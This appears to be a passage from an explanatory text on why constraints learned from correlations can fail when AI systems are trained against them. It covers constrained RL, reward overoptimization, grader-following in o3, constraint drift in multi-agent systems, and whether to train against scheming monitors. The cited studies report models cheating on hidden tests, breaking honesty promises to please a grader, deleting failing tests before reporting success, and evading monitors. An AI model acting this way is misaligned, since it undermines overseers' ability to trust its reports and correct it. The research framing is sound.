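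Limiting how far treatment moved the measurement would probably have helped in ACCORD and NICE-SUGAR, where patients with looser targets did better. In SPRINT, it would have led to more deaths. In CAST, a lower dose might have killed fewer people, but there was no sign of a benefit that would have justified any dose.

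## Do constraints hold when an AI system is trained under them?

Training can usually keep the measured state near its limit, but it is much less certain that this improves the outcome. A training process can try millions of small changes to an AI system's behaviour and keep whichever ones score best, so it is more likely to find an unusual way of meeting its target than a doctor choosing among a handful of drugs to lower a patient's blood pressure.

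### A limit on average cost

Researchers in reinforcement learning usually describe a task as a *Markov decision process*. At each step the agent is in some situation and takes an action, which earns a reward and determines the chances of each possible next situation. A *constrained Markov decision process* also attaches a cost to each step, such as 1 for a collision, and sets a limit d on the total:

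maximize E[total reward] subject to E[total cost] ≤ d

E stands for an average over many runs. A common training method maximizes reward − λ × cost, where λ is the Lagrange multiplier from the earlier comparison of constraints with objectives. After each round, it adjusts λ:

λ ← max(0, λ + η × (average cost − d))

The weight on the cost rises while the agent exceeds the limit and falls while the agent is below it. The number η sets how quickly the weight changes.

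Suppose a delivery robot can drive fast, which earns 10 per trip and causes one near miss, or carefully, which earns 6 and causes none. The limit is 0.2 near misses per trip, and η is 1.5. The robot starts by driving fast, and λ rises by 1.2 each round, from 0 to 4.8. A fast trip is now worth 10 − 4.8 = 5.2, so the robot switches to careful driving. After that, λ falls by 0.3 each round until it reaches 3.9, when fast driving is worth more again. From then on, the robot drives fast in one round out of five, averaging 0.2 near misses and earning 6.8 per trip.

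The robot uses its whole allowance of near misses and still satisfies the constraint. A limit on the average does not restrict how bad any single trip can be, and λ responds only to near misses that the sensors record.

### Inferring a constraint from demonstrations

Someone also has to decide what counts as a cost. *Inverse constrained reinforcement learning* infers this from demonstrations by people or agents who already behave acceptably. It assumes we know what reward the demonstrators were pursuing, and that they gave up some of it to satisfy an unwritten constraint.

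Scobee and Sastry (2020), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proceed roughly as follows:

1. Use the known reward to calculate how often an unconstrained agent would take each path. They assume that the probability of a path is proportional to e^(reward), so better paths are more common but worse ones still occur.
2. Among the places no demonstrator entered, find the one that the unconstrained agent would use most.
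3. Forbid it, and recalculate the probabilities of the remaining paths.
4. Repeat until forbidding another place would hardly make the demonstrations more likely.

For example, drivers cross a warehouse by one of three routes, and the known reward is higher for shorter trips. In 20 demonstrations, nobody drives through the loading bay, although it is the shortest route.

| Route | Reward | Unconstrained agent | With the bay forbidden | Demonstrations |
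|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loading bay | −1 | 67% | 0% | 0 |
| Main aisle | −2 | 24% | 73% | 15 |
| Outer corridor | −3 | 9% | 27% | 5 |

Forbidding the bay makes each of the other routes about three times as likely, so the whole set of 20 demonstrations becomes about three billion times as likely. Under this method, that increase implies that the drivers must be under a constraint.

In *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Malik and colleagues (2021) replace the list of places with a neural network that estimates how permissible each action is in each situation. They train an agent to collect the known reward under the current estimate and compare its behaviour with the demonstrations. They then make the network less permissive wherever the agent goes more often than the demonstrators, and train the agent again. This works in continuous environments, such as simulated walking robots,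 where nobody could list every place.

### Why the demonstrators stayed away

In the demonstrations, acceptable trips never pass through the loading bay. This correlation could have several explanations. Forklifts may reverse there, the drivers may not know that the bay has a second door, or they may use the main aisle to collect parts on the way, a task the known reward leaves out.

All of these explanations produce the same 20 demonstrations and the same inferred constraint. If the drivers were avoiding forklifts, enforcing the constraint prevents collisions. If they didn't know about the door, enforcing it makes every trip longer without making anyone safer. If they were collecting parts, a robot with no parts to collect takes a longer route for no benefit. More demonstrations would be stronger evidence of the avoidance but wouldn't show the reason for it.

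The method can also miss real dangers, because demonstrations reveal a constraint only where the demonstrators' own reward gave them a reason to break it. Suppose a fourth route passes through a chemical store and has a reward of −10 because it is so long. An unconstrained agent would take it about once in 12,000 trips, so 20 drivers avoiding it is almost no evidence of a constraint. A robot with a different job might earn a high reward on that route, and no constraint inferred from the drivers would stop it.

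*Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yue et al., 2025) compares inferring an explicit constraint with the simpler method of adding a correction to the reward. The correction requires less data, but it may fail to keep the agent safe in a new environment, and an explicit constraint can reduce this problem. That is a reason to prefer constraints if the demonstrators were avoiding harm, but it doesn't help us find out whether they were. In experiments on this subject, researchers typically know the right answer because they put the forbidden region there themselves, whereas a developer who learns constraints from the records of human office workers wouldn't know it in advance.

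### Training against a learned measure

The effect of stronger optimization is easier to study in chatbots. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), developers train a language model to score well on a *reward model*, a second model that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer. The score corresponds to the intermediate state.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured what happens as a language model is optimized harder for such a score. Human judgements would have been too expensive, so a large "gold" reward model replaced them. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller proxy models on most of those labels. They then optimized answers against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

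They used two methods of optimization. One was reinforcement learning. The other, *best-of-n*, generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. With both, the gold score rose at first and later fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, the gold score fits these curves:

- Best-of-n: d × (α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: d × (α − β log d)

α and β depend on the proxy. With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25, the best-of-n curve peaks at d = 2, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 150 answers. It returns to its starting level at d = 4, or the best of about 24 million. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, then tested it on up to 60,000, and it still fit.

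Larger proxies and more training data generally raised the peak gold score. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies did little better than chance. Two language models of different sizes reached their peaks at almost the same divergence, so the larger one did not exploit the proxy sooner. Adding a KL penalty during reinforcement learning had much the same effect as stopping training early. For a given divergence, it raised the proxy score but did not measurably improve the gold score, although the researchers warn that this may depend on the training settings.

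Gao and colleagues also discuss a case where informative answers tend to be both good and long. A reward model may then treat length as a sign of quality, and training will produce longer answers that are no better. They expect a common cause like this to behave like noise, with the true score rising less than the proxy suggests. They attribute the eventual fall in the true score mainly to answers unlike any the proxy was trained on. But length can also do harm, and in other experiments they saw trained models give very long answers where people would have preferred short ones. Forcing answers to be longer then resembles forcing teams in the football league to keep possession, which did harm even within the observed range. The experiment did not separate these explanations.

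The gold model is a stand-in for people, and Gao and colleagues thought their language models were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately. But the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still presents the general pattern as an important failure and recommends checking trained systems with human judgements not used in training.

### Stopping each score at a threshold

*Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz et al., 2023) uses constraints to stop optimizing a reward before quality falls. The reward has several components, each useful only up to some level. Adding the components together lets one score go too high while another lags behind. The paper instead sets a threshold for each component and adjusts its weight with a separate λ, so that a component loses influence once its score is high enough.

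*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes a version with one reward model. The researchers first train without a penalty and plot the proxy score against a gold score to find the proxy score at which the gold score peaks. They then train a new model to reach that proxy score while staying as close as possible to the original model.

Moskovitz and colleagues report better results on their evaluation measures when they keep each component's score within its useful range. They also find that this range depends on how the components are correlated. A threshold found by optimizing one component alone may therefore be wrong for training on several at once.

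This is good evidence that a threshold can control optimization, but weaker evidence for thresholds taken from past successes. Moskovitz and colleagues found their thresholds by optimizing and tracking how another measure of quality rose and then fell, much as a medical trial tries several doses and counts deaths. Records of good answers alone aren't enough to draw this curve. The curve also depends on the starting model and the training method, so a threshold may need checking again when either changes.

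### How far a correlation can be trusted

In *Correlated Proxies* (2024), Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan define reward hacking in terms of a correlation that stops holding under optimization. They start from a *base policy*, an existing way of behaving such as typical human driving. A proxy is r-correlated if it has a positive correlation r with the true reward over the situations and actions that the base policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when optimizing such a proxy gives a lower true reward than the base policy does.

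One of their examples is a motorway on which an AI system controls some of the cars. In ordinary driving, a higher average speed goes with shorter commutes. But a controlled car can raise the average speed by waiting on the slip road and holding up everyone behind it, so that traffic already on the motorway flows freely. The people in the queue have a worse commute than they would if humans drove all the cars.

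The paper also proves a limit on how badly this can go. Measure both rewards in standard deviations from their averages under the base policy. The proxy then equals r times the true reward, plus a remainder that is uncorrelated with the true reward. A new policy can raise the proxy by raising the true reward or by raising the remainder. How much it can raise the remainder depends on how far it departs from the base policy:

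true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √(1 − r²) × √χ²) / r

Here χ² measures the departure. Each combination of situation and action contributes the square of its new frequency divided by its old frequency, and χ² is 1 less than the sum of these terms.

The football league from the start shows what this means for a constraint. Treat a team's strength as the situation, high or lower possession as the action, and the chance of winning as the true reward. The correlation r is then 0.51. Originally, strong teams with high possession accounted for 40% of matches and weak teams with high possession for 10%. Under the rule, each accounts for half, so

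χ² = 0.5²/0.4 + 0.5²/0.1 − 1 = 2.125

The table compares the rule with merely counting the matches that had high possession anyway. Both raise possession by one standard deviation.

| Change | √χ² | Win rate changes by at least | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count only high-possession matches | 1.00 | +5.1 points | +9.5 points |
| Order every team to have high possession | 1.46 | −9.2 points | −2.5 points |

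The bound guarantees a benefit from selecting matches but not from forcing possession. Applying the rule to only a tenth of the matches would still leave the bound negative, because the proxy gain and √χ² both shrink to a tenth.

This result partly supports acting on a correlation. Anyone who can score existing behaviour on both rewards can estimate r without a causal theory, whereas the stopping rule of Karwowski and colleagues needs an angle that can't be calculated from the observed correlation. However, the guarantee covers only behaviour in the record. If teams meet the rule by passing among their defenders, and no team did so before, χ² is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee.

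Laidlaw and colleagues turn the bound into a training method by subtracting a multiple of √χ² from the proxy reward. Chatbot developers usually penalize the KL divergence between the old and new choices of action instead. The χ² penalty covers the situations the agent reaches as well as its choices in them, which matters because many small changes in steering can take a car somewhere new. It also grows much more when a rare action becomes common. In the earlier example of a disastrous action that became 1,000 times as common, the KL divergence is only about 0.006, while χ² is about 1.

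In tests on motorway traffic, pandemic restrictions, insulin doses and a chatbot, the method prevented reward hacking better than the usual penalty on actions. Someone still has to choose how heavily to weight the method's penalty.

### Behaviour that spreads alongside the reward

Training can also spread behaviour that nobody rewards. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show that a version of the Price equation from evolutionary biology describes how this happens. Let ω be the factor by which one training update changes the probability of an answer, and let s be 1 if the answer has some trait and 0 if it doesn't. The trait's frequency T then changes by

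ΔT = Cov(ω, s)

Suppose half of a model's answers use a certain phrase. Of these, 60% are correct, compared with 40% of the others. An update makes every correct answer 10% more likely and every wrong answer 10% less likely. The phrase now appears in 0.5 × (0.6 × 1.1 + 0.4 × 0.9) = 51% of answers, although the reward depended only on correctness. If training kept reweighting the same answers until no wrong ones remained, the phrase would appear in 60% of them.

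Soubki and colleagues tested this on a small language model with half a billion parameters, which they trained on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with a user's hint, and they varied how often the hints were right. They rewarded only correct answers. After training, they gave the model 512 questions with wrong hints and checked whether its answer changed when the hint did. They repeated the training three times for each condition.

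| Hints that were right in training | Runs that ended up following almost every wrong hint |
|---|---|
| No hints | 0 of 3 |
| 10% | 0 of 3 |
| 25% | 0 of 3 |
| 50% | 1 of 3 |
| 75% | 2 of 3 |
| 90% | 2 of 3 |

The model trained without hints learned to answer 99% of the questions correctly, so following hints was worse than doing the arithmetic even when 90% of the hints were right. Following hints was apparently easier to learn, though. The model was small and there were only three runs per condition, so the table gives little idea of how often larger systems would learn to follow hints instead of doing the arithmetic. It does show that a correctly specified reward isn't enough to prevent this.

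The same process would affect the ways an agent satisfies a constraint. If training rewards a low reading on some measure, every behaviour that accompanies low readings becomes more common, including shortcuts. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a simple estimate of how quickly this happens for one common method of reinforcement learning. The push that a behaviour receives in each batch is

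κη × π × Ā

where κη is a constant of the training method, π is the share of attempts that contain the behaviour, and Ā is how much better than average those attempts score. A shortcut that appears in 1% of attempts gets a tenth of the push that it would get at 10%. A rare shortcut therefore spreads slowly at first and faster as it becomes common, and a short test could end before anyone notices it. The report found that starting frequency and advantage together predicted changes in behaviour better than starting frequency alone.

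### Systems that follow the grader

An AI system might also learn to predict what its *grader*, the automated process that scores its answers, will reward. It would then satisfy a constraint only in the ways the grader checks. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, nobody can tell from behaviour alone that the system is doing this.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, test whether a model follows its grader by changing what it has learned about the grader's preferences. They train one copy of the model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles, in which the grader prefers one thing and the developer's leadership prefers the opposite. They train a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. If the model follows the grader, each copy should favor its grader's supposed preference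 more than the other copy does.

They first checked the method on models deliberately trained to please a known party, and in their test on short Python tasks it identified the right party each time. They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. One test required the model to break an explicit promise of honesty in order to complete a task. It broke the promise this often:

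| Version of o3 | Documents: grader rewards finishing the task | Documents: grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. Across 14 coding evaluations that measured neutral style choices, such as single or double quotation marks, the later versions also tended to follow the grader more. Their response to conflicts that did not involve the grader changed little. The method also identified a version of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, that others had trained to cheat on tests. That version shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the ordinary version.

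These versions of o3 had no safety training, so the finding may not apply to the model that OpenAI released. Højmark and colleagues also stress that their results hold only for the kinds of task they tested. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) looked for the same effect in Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find it. Training can therefore make a model follow the grader, but it does not always do so.

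Researchers have mostly used informal arguments to explain why training makes some traits more common. In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), van der Weij and colleagues propose a mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures responsible. *Physics of RL* hypothesizes, based on a toy model, that more diverse reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely. In the model, if training is varied enough, reasoning about reward can become dominant even if it was rare at the start.

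The formula from the Beam report shows why this is plausible. Suppose that a trick specific to one environment appears in 1% of attempts in that environment, that reasoning about the grader appears in 0.2% of attempts in every environment, and that both improve the score equally. If there is only one environment, training reinforces the trick five times as strongly as reasoning about the grader. If training is spread evenly over ten environments, each with its own trick, any one trick appears in only 0.1% of all attempts, and training reinforces reasoning about the grader twice as strongly as that trick. A developer who adds environments to stop an agent from relying on one loophole might therefore encourage a strategy that finds loopholes in all of them.

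There is more direct evidence that current systems take shortcuts when they can. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* trained language models in four games with built-in loopholes, one of which involved a proxy metric, and found that the models often learned to exploit the loopholes without being told to. Højmark and colleagues also cite an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, an organization that tests AI systems. The model used its intermediate submissions to extract information about hidden tests, and METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same setup.

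None of these experiments trained a system under a constraint taken from past successes, but they give reason to doubt that a system will meet such a constraint the way successful cases did.

### Constraints that weaken during a task

A constraint may also stop working after training, as agents pass work to each other. *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) calls this *constraint drift*. For example, an instruction not to delete files outside one folder may be summarized as "clean up irrelevant files", and the next agent sees only the summary. Permission to inspect a system can turn into permission to edit it. Private information can pass between agents even if it never appears in the final answer. It may also be unclear from the records who authorized an action. The paper also describes *utility-induced drift*, in which the system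 does better at its task by weakening a constraint, for example by deleting a failing test before reporting success.

One study examined information leaks in 4,979 recorded tasks from healthcare, finance, law and business. It replayed the records with a filter on the final answer only, then with added checks on the agents' messages and shared memory. The table gives the share of tasks with a leak in each place.

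| | Final answer | Messages between agents | Shared memory | Anywhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 27.2% | 68.8% | 46.7% | 68.9% |
| Filter on the final answer | 2.9% | 68.8% | 46.7% | 68.8% |
| Checks on all three | 2.9% | 3.3% | 2.7% | 5.7% |

The filter hardly changed the share of tasks with a leak somewhere, though it cut leaks in final answers by nearly nine-tenths. Measuring only final answers would therefore overstate its effect.

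Li and colleagues instead propose requiring each run to satisfy the constraint before training compares its usefulness with that of other runs. A run that leaks data receives a penalty that a better final answer can't offset. The delivery robot could then no longer make up for a fast trip with four careful ones, provided that the check detects every near miss. To see whether useful rules of this kind exist, Li and colleagues searched for ways to remove private information from the recorded tasks while keeping leaks below 2%. The strictest rule prevented every leak but also removed all the information that the final answers were allowed to contain. A more selective rule kept all of that information and had a leak rate of 1.7%.

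The agents in these recordings couldn't react to the new checks, and the study did not test utility-induced drift. It therefore shows that the checks would have caught most of the recorded leaks, but not whether they would still work on agents trained to succeed despite them.

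## Choosing and testing a constraint for an AI agent

A software company uses AI agents to write code. An agent's change causes an incident, such as an outage, 2.6% of the time when the agent runs the tests before merging the change into the shared code, and 8.4% of the time when it doesn't. Overall, 5.5% of tasks lead to an incident. The company is considering requiring tests before every merge, and hopes this will lower the overall rate to 2.6%.

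The company and its figures are invented. Half of its tasks are well specified, meaning that the request makes clear what the code should do. Agents run tests on 80% of these tasks but on only 20% of the others, because it is hard to test code without knowing what it is for. Out of 1,000 tasks:

| | Tests run | No tests | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well specified | 4 incidents in 400 (1%) | 2 in 100 (2%) | 6 in 500 (1.2%) |
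| Poorly specified | 9 in 100 (9%) | 40 in 400 (10%) | 49 in 500 (9.8%) |
| All tasks | 13 in 500 (2.6%) | 42 in 500 (8.4%) | 55 in 1,000 (5.5%) |

Running tests lowers the incident rate by one percentage point for both kinds of task. The rest of the 5.8-point gap in the bottom row arises because 80% of the tested tasks were well specified, compared with 20% of the untested ones. If agents had to test everything, half of the tested tasks would be well specified:

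0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 9% = 5.0%

So the rule helps, unlike the possession rule in the football league, but it prevents 5 incidents per 1,000 tasks instead of the 29 the company hoped for.

Even this assumes that agents run real tests. An agent can also comply by writing an empty test, which checks nothing and always passes. If every agent does this, including those that used to run real tests, the rates are those of untested code:

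0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 10% = 6.0%

If real testing is equally common for both kinds of task, the incident rate falls linearly from 6% when no tasks have real tests to 5% when all of them do. The rate was 5.5% before the rule, so the rule does harm if it pushes the share of tasks with real tests below half.

In *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when real coding agents are told to write tests, using several models and 500 software issues. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 normally wrote new test files for only 2.4% of the issues. A prompt asking for tests made it write them for another 93.2%, but the number of issues it solved stayed at 359. With the prompt, it solved 27 issues that it had previously failed and failed 27 that it had previously solved.

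Two other models solved 13 and 9 fewer issues when told not to write new tests. Chance could explain both differences, though the data are also compatible with a loss of about six percentage points. Each model attempted each issue only once per prompt, and some of the comparisons used different software versions. The study measured whether agents solved the issue, not whether their code later caused an incident.

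The test files contained many more statements that print a value than statements that check one. For example, one model averaged 19 prints and 3 checks on the issues it solved. Printing can help an agent find a bug, but an agent could satisfy a rule that only requires a test file by creating an empty one. However, *REAgent* (2026), which describes a system that generates tests for coding agents, reports that even imperfect tests can substantially improve the agents' work.

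### A procedure for the company

The company can do much of the work before it enforces anything:

1. **Name the outcome.** The company could count incidents in the 30 days after each task. It should include tasks that agents abandon, because otherwise an agent could improve the rate by giving up on anything difficult.

2. **List what could cause both the state and the outcome.** Besides the quality of the request, candidates include the size of the change, the age of the code and the model that wrote it. If the company has recorded these, it can adjust for them, as in the 5.0% calculation. The list may also suggest a better rule. Poorly specified tasks cause 49 of the 55 incidents, so agents could ask for clarification before they start. If clarity itself prevents incidents, this could bring the rate down to 1.2%. But well-specified tasks may simply be easier, so this is another correlation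 to test.

3. **List the ways to comply and what each costs the agent.** Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, recommends imagining how people could game a measure before adopting it. A full test run might take 20 minutes and an empty test a few seconds. An agent could also delete a failing test or run tests on an unrelated part of the code. The company can block some of these routes by keeping its own tests where agents can't edit them. It can also plant a bug in a copy of the code and see whether the agent's tests catch it, which an empty test never will.

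4. **Keep the threshold within the observed range.** Agents have already run tests on both kinds of task, so the company has some evidence about each. It would have none for a rule that tests must cover 95% of the code if no past change had more than 70% coverage.

5. **Randomize enforcement.** The company should apply the rule to a random half of the work and compare incidents in the two halves.

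6. **Keep one measure of the outcome out of training.** For example, engineers could inspect a random sample of merged changes and never use their findings to reward an agent.

7. **Set a date or a sign for withdrawal.** The rule could expire after six months unless the trial shows a benefit. It could end sooner if agents' tests begin to catch fewer planted bugs than before the rule, since this would show up long before a change in the incident rate. Without such a commitment a provisional rule can easily become permanent, as happened with some of the drugs that the FDA approved on surrogates.

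Because the trial measures the rule's total effect, the company doesn't also have to satisfy the formal surrogate criteria.

### What the trial costs

A common formula gives the number of tasks needed in each half of the trial, where p₁ is the incident rate without the rule and p₂ the rate with it:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when the rule has no effect. The 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. Starting from 5.5%, the company would need:

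- for a fall to 2.6%, about 720 tasks per arm
- for a fall to 5.0%, about 31,000 tasks per arm
- for a rise to 6.0%, about 34,000 tasks per arm

A company that believed the correlation would plan a trial of 720. If the true fall is only to 5.0%, a trial of that size would have about a 6% chance of finding a significant improvement. The company would probably conclude, also mistakenly, that tests don't matter.

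At 1,000 tasks a day, a trial with 31,000 tasks per arm takes about two months. The trial may need to be larger because agents working on the same code affect each other's results, which makes it safer to assign whole projects to each arm, and tasks within a project tend to have similar outcomes. With m tasks per project and a correlation of ρ between their outcomes, the required number of tasks grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With 100 tasks per project, even a correlation of 0.01 roughly doubles the size of the trial.

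The analysis should include every task assigned to the rule, even those where the agent didn't comply. Agents may comply more often on well-specified tasks, just as healthier patients more often reached the oxygen-delivery targets. If the company trains its agents during the trial, it also needs a separate copy of the model for each arm. Otherwise, habits that agents learn under the rule will spread to the comparison group.

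The analysis should also cover each month separately. Suppose agents run real tests in the first month, and incidents fall to 5.0%. In the second month they learn to write empty tests, and incidents rise to 6.0%. The average is 5.5%, the same as without the rule, so the trial would show no effect even though the rule is now increasing incidents.

### A randomized test of team procedures

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized experiment on procedures for AI agents. It examines why a team of agents can behave less safely than a single agent running on the same model. In one task, agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient, but the data made it impossible to do both. In a second task, agents built a news recommender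 that had to attract views while avoiding misinformation.

The basic team had a manager and eight coders. The researchers randomly assigned different procedures to such teams. They used five of Anthropic's Claude models, typically with about 30 runs for each combination of model and procedure. The safety score was the share of sepsis cases caught or the share of recommended articles that weren't misinformation. The table shows the average difference from the basic team, in percentage points.

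| | Sepsis | News recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat | +12.5 (not significant) | +4.3 |
| Safety lead | +26.4 | +1.5 (not significant) |
| Safety document | +15.2 | +5.3 |
| Safety lead and document | +31.8 | +8.5 |
| Single agent instead of a team | +24.1 | +12.4 |

The safety lead was a coder who was responsible for the safety of the whole system and was allowed to change any part of it. The manager wrote the safety document before dividing up the work. Using both a safety lead and a safety document was the most reliable procedure. Having agents review each other's work didn't reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems.

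The sepsis results also include something close to the company's rule. After adjusting for other differences, runs in which an agent tested the complete program scored about 10 points higher than runs in which none did. This correlation might lead someone to tell every agent to test the complete program. Srinivasan and colleagues tried a procedure that made every coder responsible for the system's safety and told them to test it from end to end, but it didn't close the gap with a single agent. Testing may still be useful, since telling agents to test doesn't guarantee that they do it well.

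Srinivasan and colleagues make the same distinction. Testing, noticing harm and trying to fix it statistically account for 76% of the safety lead's benefit on the sepsis task. The total benefit is a causal effect because the researchers assigned the procedures at random, but the 76% share is not, because nobody assigned those steps.

The averages also don't show how much the models differed. On the sepsis task, a safety lead raised the score by 79 points for Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, and made almost no difference for Opus 4.1. A company that changes its model may therefore need to retest its rules.

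An agent could also use shortcuts to improve its safety score. A recommender could do so by returning a short list, because empty places counted as free of misinformation. Srinivasan and colleagues excluded runs with 35 or fewer of the 50 requested articles. On the sepsis task, a program could catch every case by treating everyone, so a higher safety score isn't always better. They aimed to match a single agent's balance between safety and cost.

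The experiment is good evidence about the procedures as a whole, including whatever methods the agents chose. But the agents only received instructions and were not trained under the procedures. Training might teach a team to satisfy its safety lead without making the system safer.

### Train on a measure or hold it back?

The company could reward agents for catching planted bugs, or it could keep that test secret and use it only to check them. AI safety researchers disagree about a similar choice. Developers can train a model to do well on a measure that correlates with *alignment* (having the aims its developers intended), or they can save the measure for testing the model after training. One such measure is a *probe*, a small classifier that looks for signs of deception in a model's internal activity.

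*Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* (mattmacdermott, 2025) argues for saving a misalignment test for validation instead of using it in training. In its example, only 10% of training methods produce an aligned model, and the test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. If developers use the test only to discard models after training, 9 aligned and 9 misaligned models pass out of every 100. A model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned, and developers need to train five or six models on average to get one that passes.

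The post then assumes that a tiny change can make any misaligned model pass the test. Training on the test would probably make that change and leave the model misaligned. Nearly every model would then pass, but still only about 10% would be aligned. The difference between selecting cases and setting the state therefore applies to whole models too.

In *It is reasonable to research how to use model internals*, Neel Nanda replies that all training optimizes some proxy for good behaviour. Developers already reward models for answers that look good, so it isn't obvious why they should never reward signs of good behaviour in a model's internal activity. Nanda argues that training tends to find the easiest solution, so a measure may remain reliable if behaving well is easier than fooling it. Experiments are needed to test whether this is true of a particular measure. Nanda is more worried about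 methods that keep retraining the probe as the model changes, because the model might end up with internal activity that no probe can read.

*When should we train against a scheming monitor*, a post on the Alignment Forum, expresses the disagreement as a formula. A model may be aligned (A), a schemer that a monitor can detect (W), or a schemer that it can't detect (S). Here, scheming means hiding bad aims from the developers. Training against the monitor removes the detectable schemers. Let R be the factor by which training changes the ratio of aligned models to undetectable schemers. Training doesn't increase the chance of an undetectable schemer if

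R ≥ 1 + P(W)/P(A)

In the post's example, 30% of models are aligned, 60% are detectable schemers and 10% are undetectable schemers. R must be at least 3 to keep the chance of an undetectable schemer from rising. If R is 1, the ratio of aligned models to undetectable schemers stays at 3 to 1, so after training 75% of models are aligned, but the chance of an undetectable schemer has risen from 10% to 25%. If R is 3, the ratio becomes 9 to 1 and the chance stays at 10%.

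Discarding the models that the monitor catches also leaves a ratio of 3 to 1, so the chance of an undetectable schemer is the same 25%. Training on the monitor is therefore better than discarding those models when R is above 1, and worse when R is below 1. In mattmacdermott's example, R is about 0.1 because training turns detectable misaligned models into undetectable ones. Nanda thinks some methods may achieve a much higher R, so the two sides disagree more about the value of R than about the principle.

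Nobody has a reliable way to estimate R. The post suggests training against some monitors and checking the result with others. A commenter objects that developers don't have enough independent monitors to do this, and that training against a monitor makes it unreliable for measurement. The author replies that training can still be reasonable for failures that are frequent and individually minor, because seeing them repeatedly has little value.

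Keeping a measure out of training may not protect it. Aether Research's *Held out monitors sometimes degrade even when not trained* found that training against one measure can weaken another not used in training. The damage can also be hard to detect. OpenAI once accidentally let a grader see models' written reasoning during training, then checked whether the reasoning had become less useful for monitoring. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* concludes that the evidence rules out a huge and obvious effect but not serious damage.

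It seems reasonable for the company to train on planted bugs, because catching them requires a test that actually checks the code. But agents could learn to catch only the kinds of bug the company usually plants. The company should therefore keep the engineers' inspections of merged changes out of training, and the engineers should look for different signs of trouble. The company should also avoid repeatedly using those inspections to choose between versions of its agents, since that would gradually select for agents that pass them.

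### Constraints from known dynamics

Engineers who have equations for how a machine moves can choose a constraint without a correlation, by working out which commands would make the machine unsafe. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) describes *control barrier functions* as a widely used tool for this.

Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, start with a function h(x) that is zero or positive in every safe state x. They permit only commands for which

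dh/dt ≥ −α(h(x))

Here dh/dt is the rate at which h changes, and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The system can move towards danger, but it has to slow down as it gets closer, and it can't cross the boundary, where h is zero.

Suppose a cart must stay at least 2 metres from a wall. Let h be its distance from the wall minus 2, let α(h) be 0.5h, and suppose the cart can change speed instantly. At 12 metres it can approach at up to 5 metres per second, at 4 metres it can approach at up to 1, and at 2 metres it has to stop. If its navigation system requests 3 metres per second at a distance of 4 metres, a filter reduces this to 1. The filter leaves safe requests unchanged.

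If the model is accurate and every state has a command that satisfies the condition, a cart that starts in the safe region never leaves it, however hard the navigation system optimizes. That is a much stronger guarantee than any correlation can give. But to get it, engineers need to know how every command changes the state and which states are safe. A real cart takes time to brake, so even this simple example would need a better model.

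Nobody has equations like this for how a change to a program affects the chance of an outage. Researchers can try to learn a barrier from examples instead, as *BarrierSteer* (2026) does for the internal states of language models. The paper says this provides no worst-case guarantee, because the data are limited and a state that looks safe can still produce unsafe text. A learned barrier still depends on a correlation, as do constraints inferred from demonstrations.

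### Removing an option

The company could also prevent an agent from taking a harmful action at all, for example by giving its agents no way to delete customer data. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) checks each action an agent proposes against a written policy before the action takes effect. The policy is in Lean, a programming language for computer-checked proofs. In tests with five models, agents without the check took at least 33 forbidden actions, and agents with it took none. When the system showed agents which rule they had broken, their success at the tasks didn't change significantly.

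This works well when people can identify the harmful action in advance and agents don't need it for their work. It doesn't require knowing how often the action causes harm. However, the check catches only what the policy forbids. If the policy forbids deleting a file but permits overwriting it with nothing, an agent can still destroy the data. The company also can't forbid merging, because it uses the agents for that, and a harmful change may look much like a useful one.

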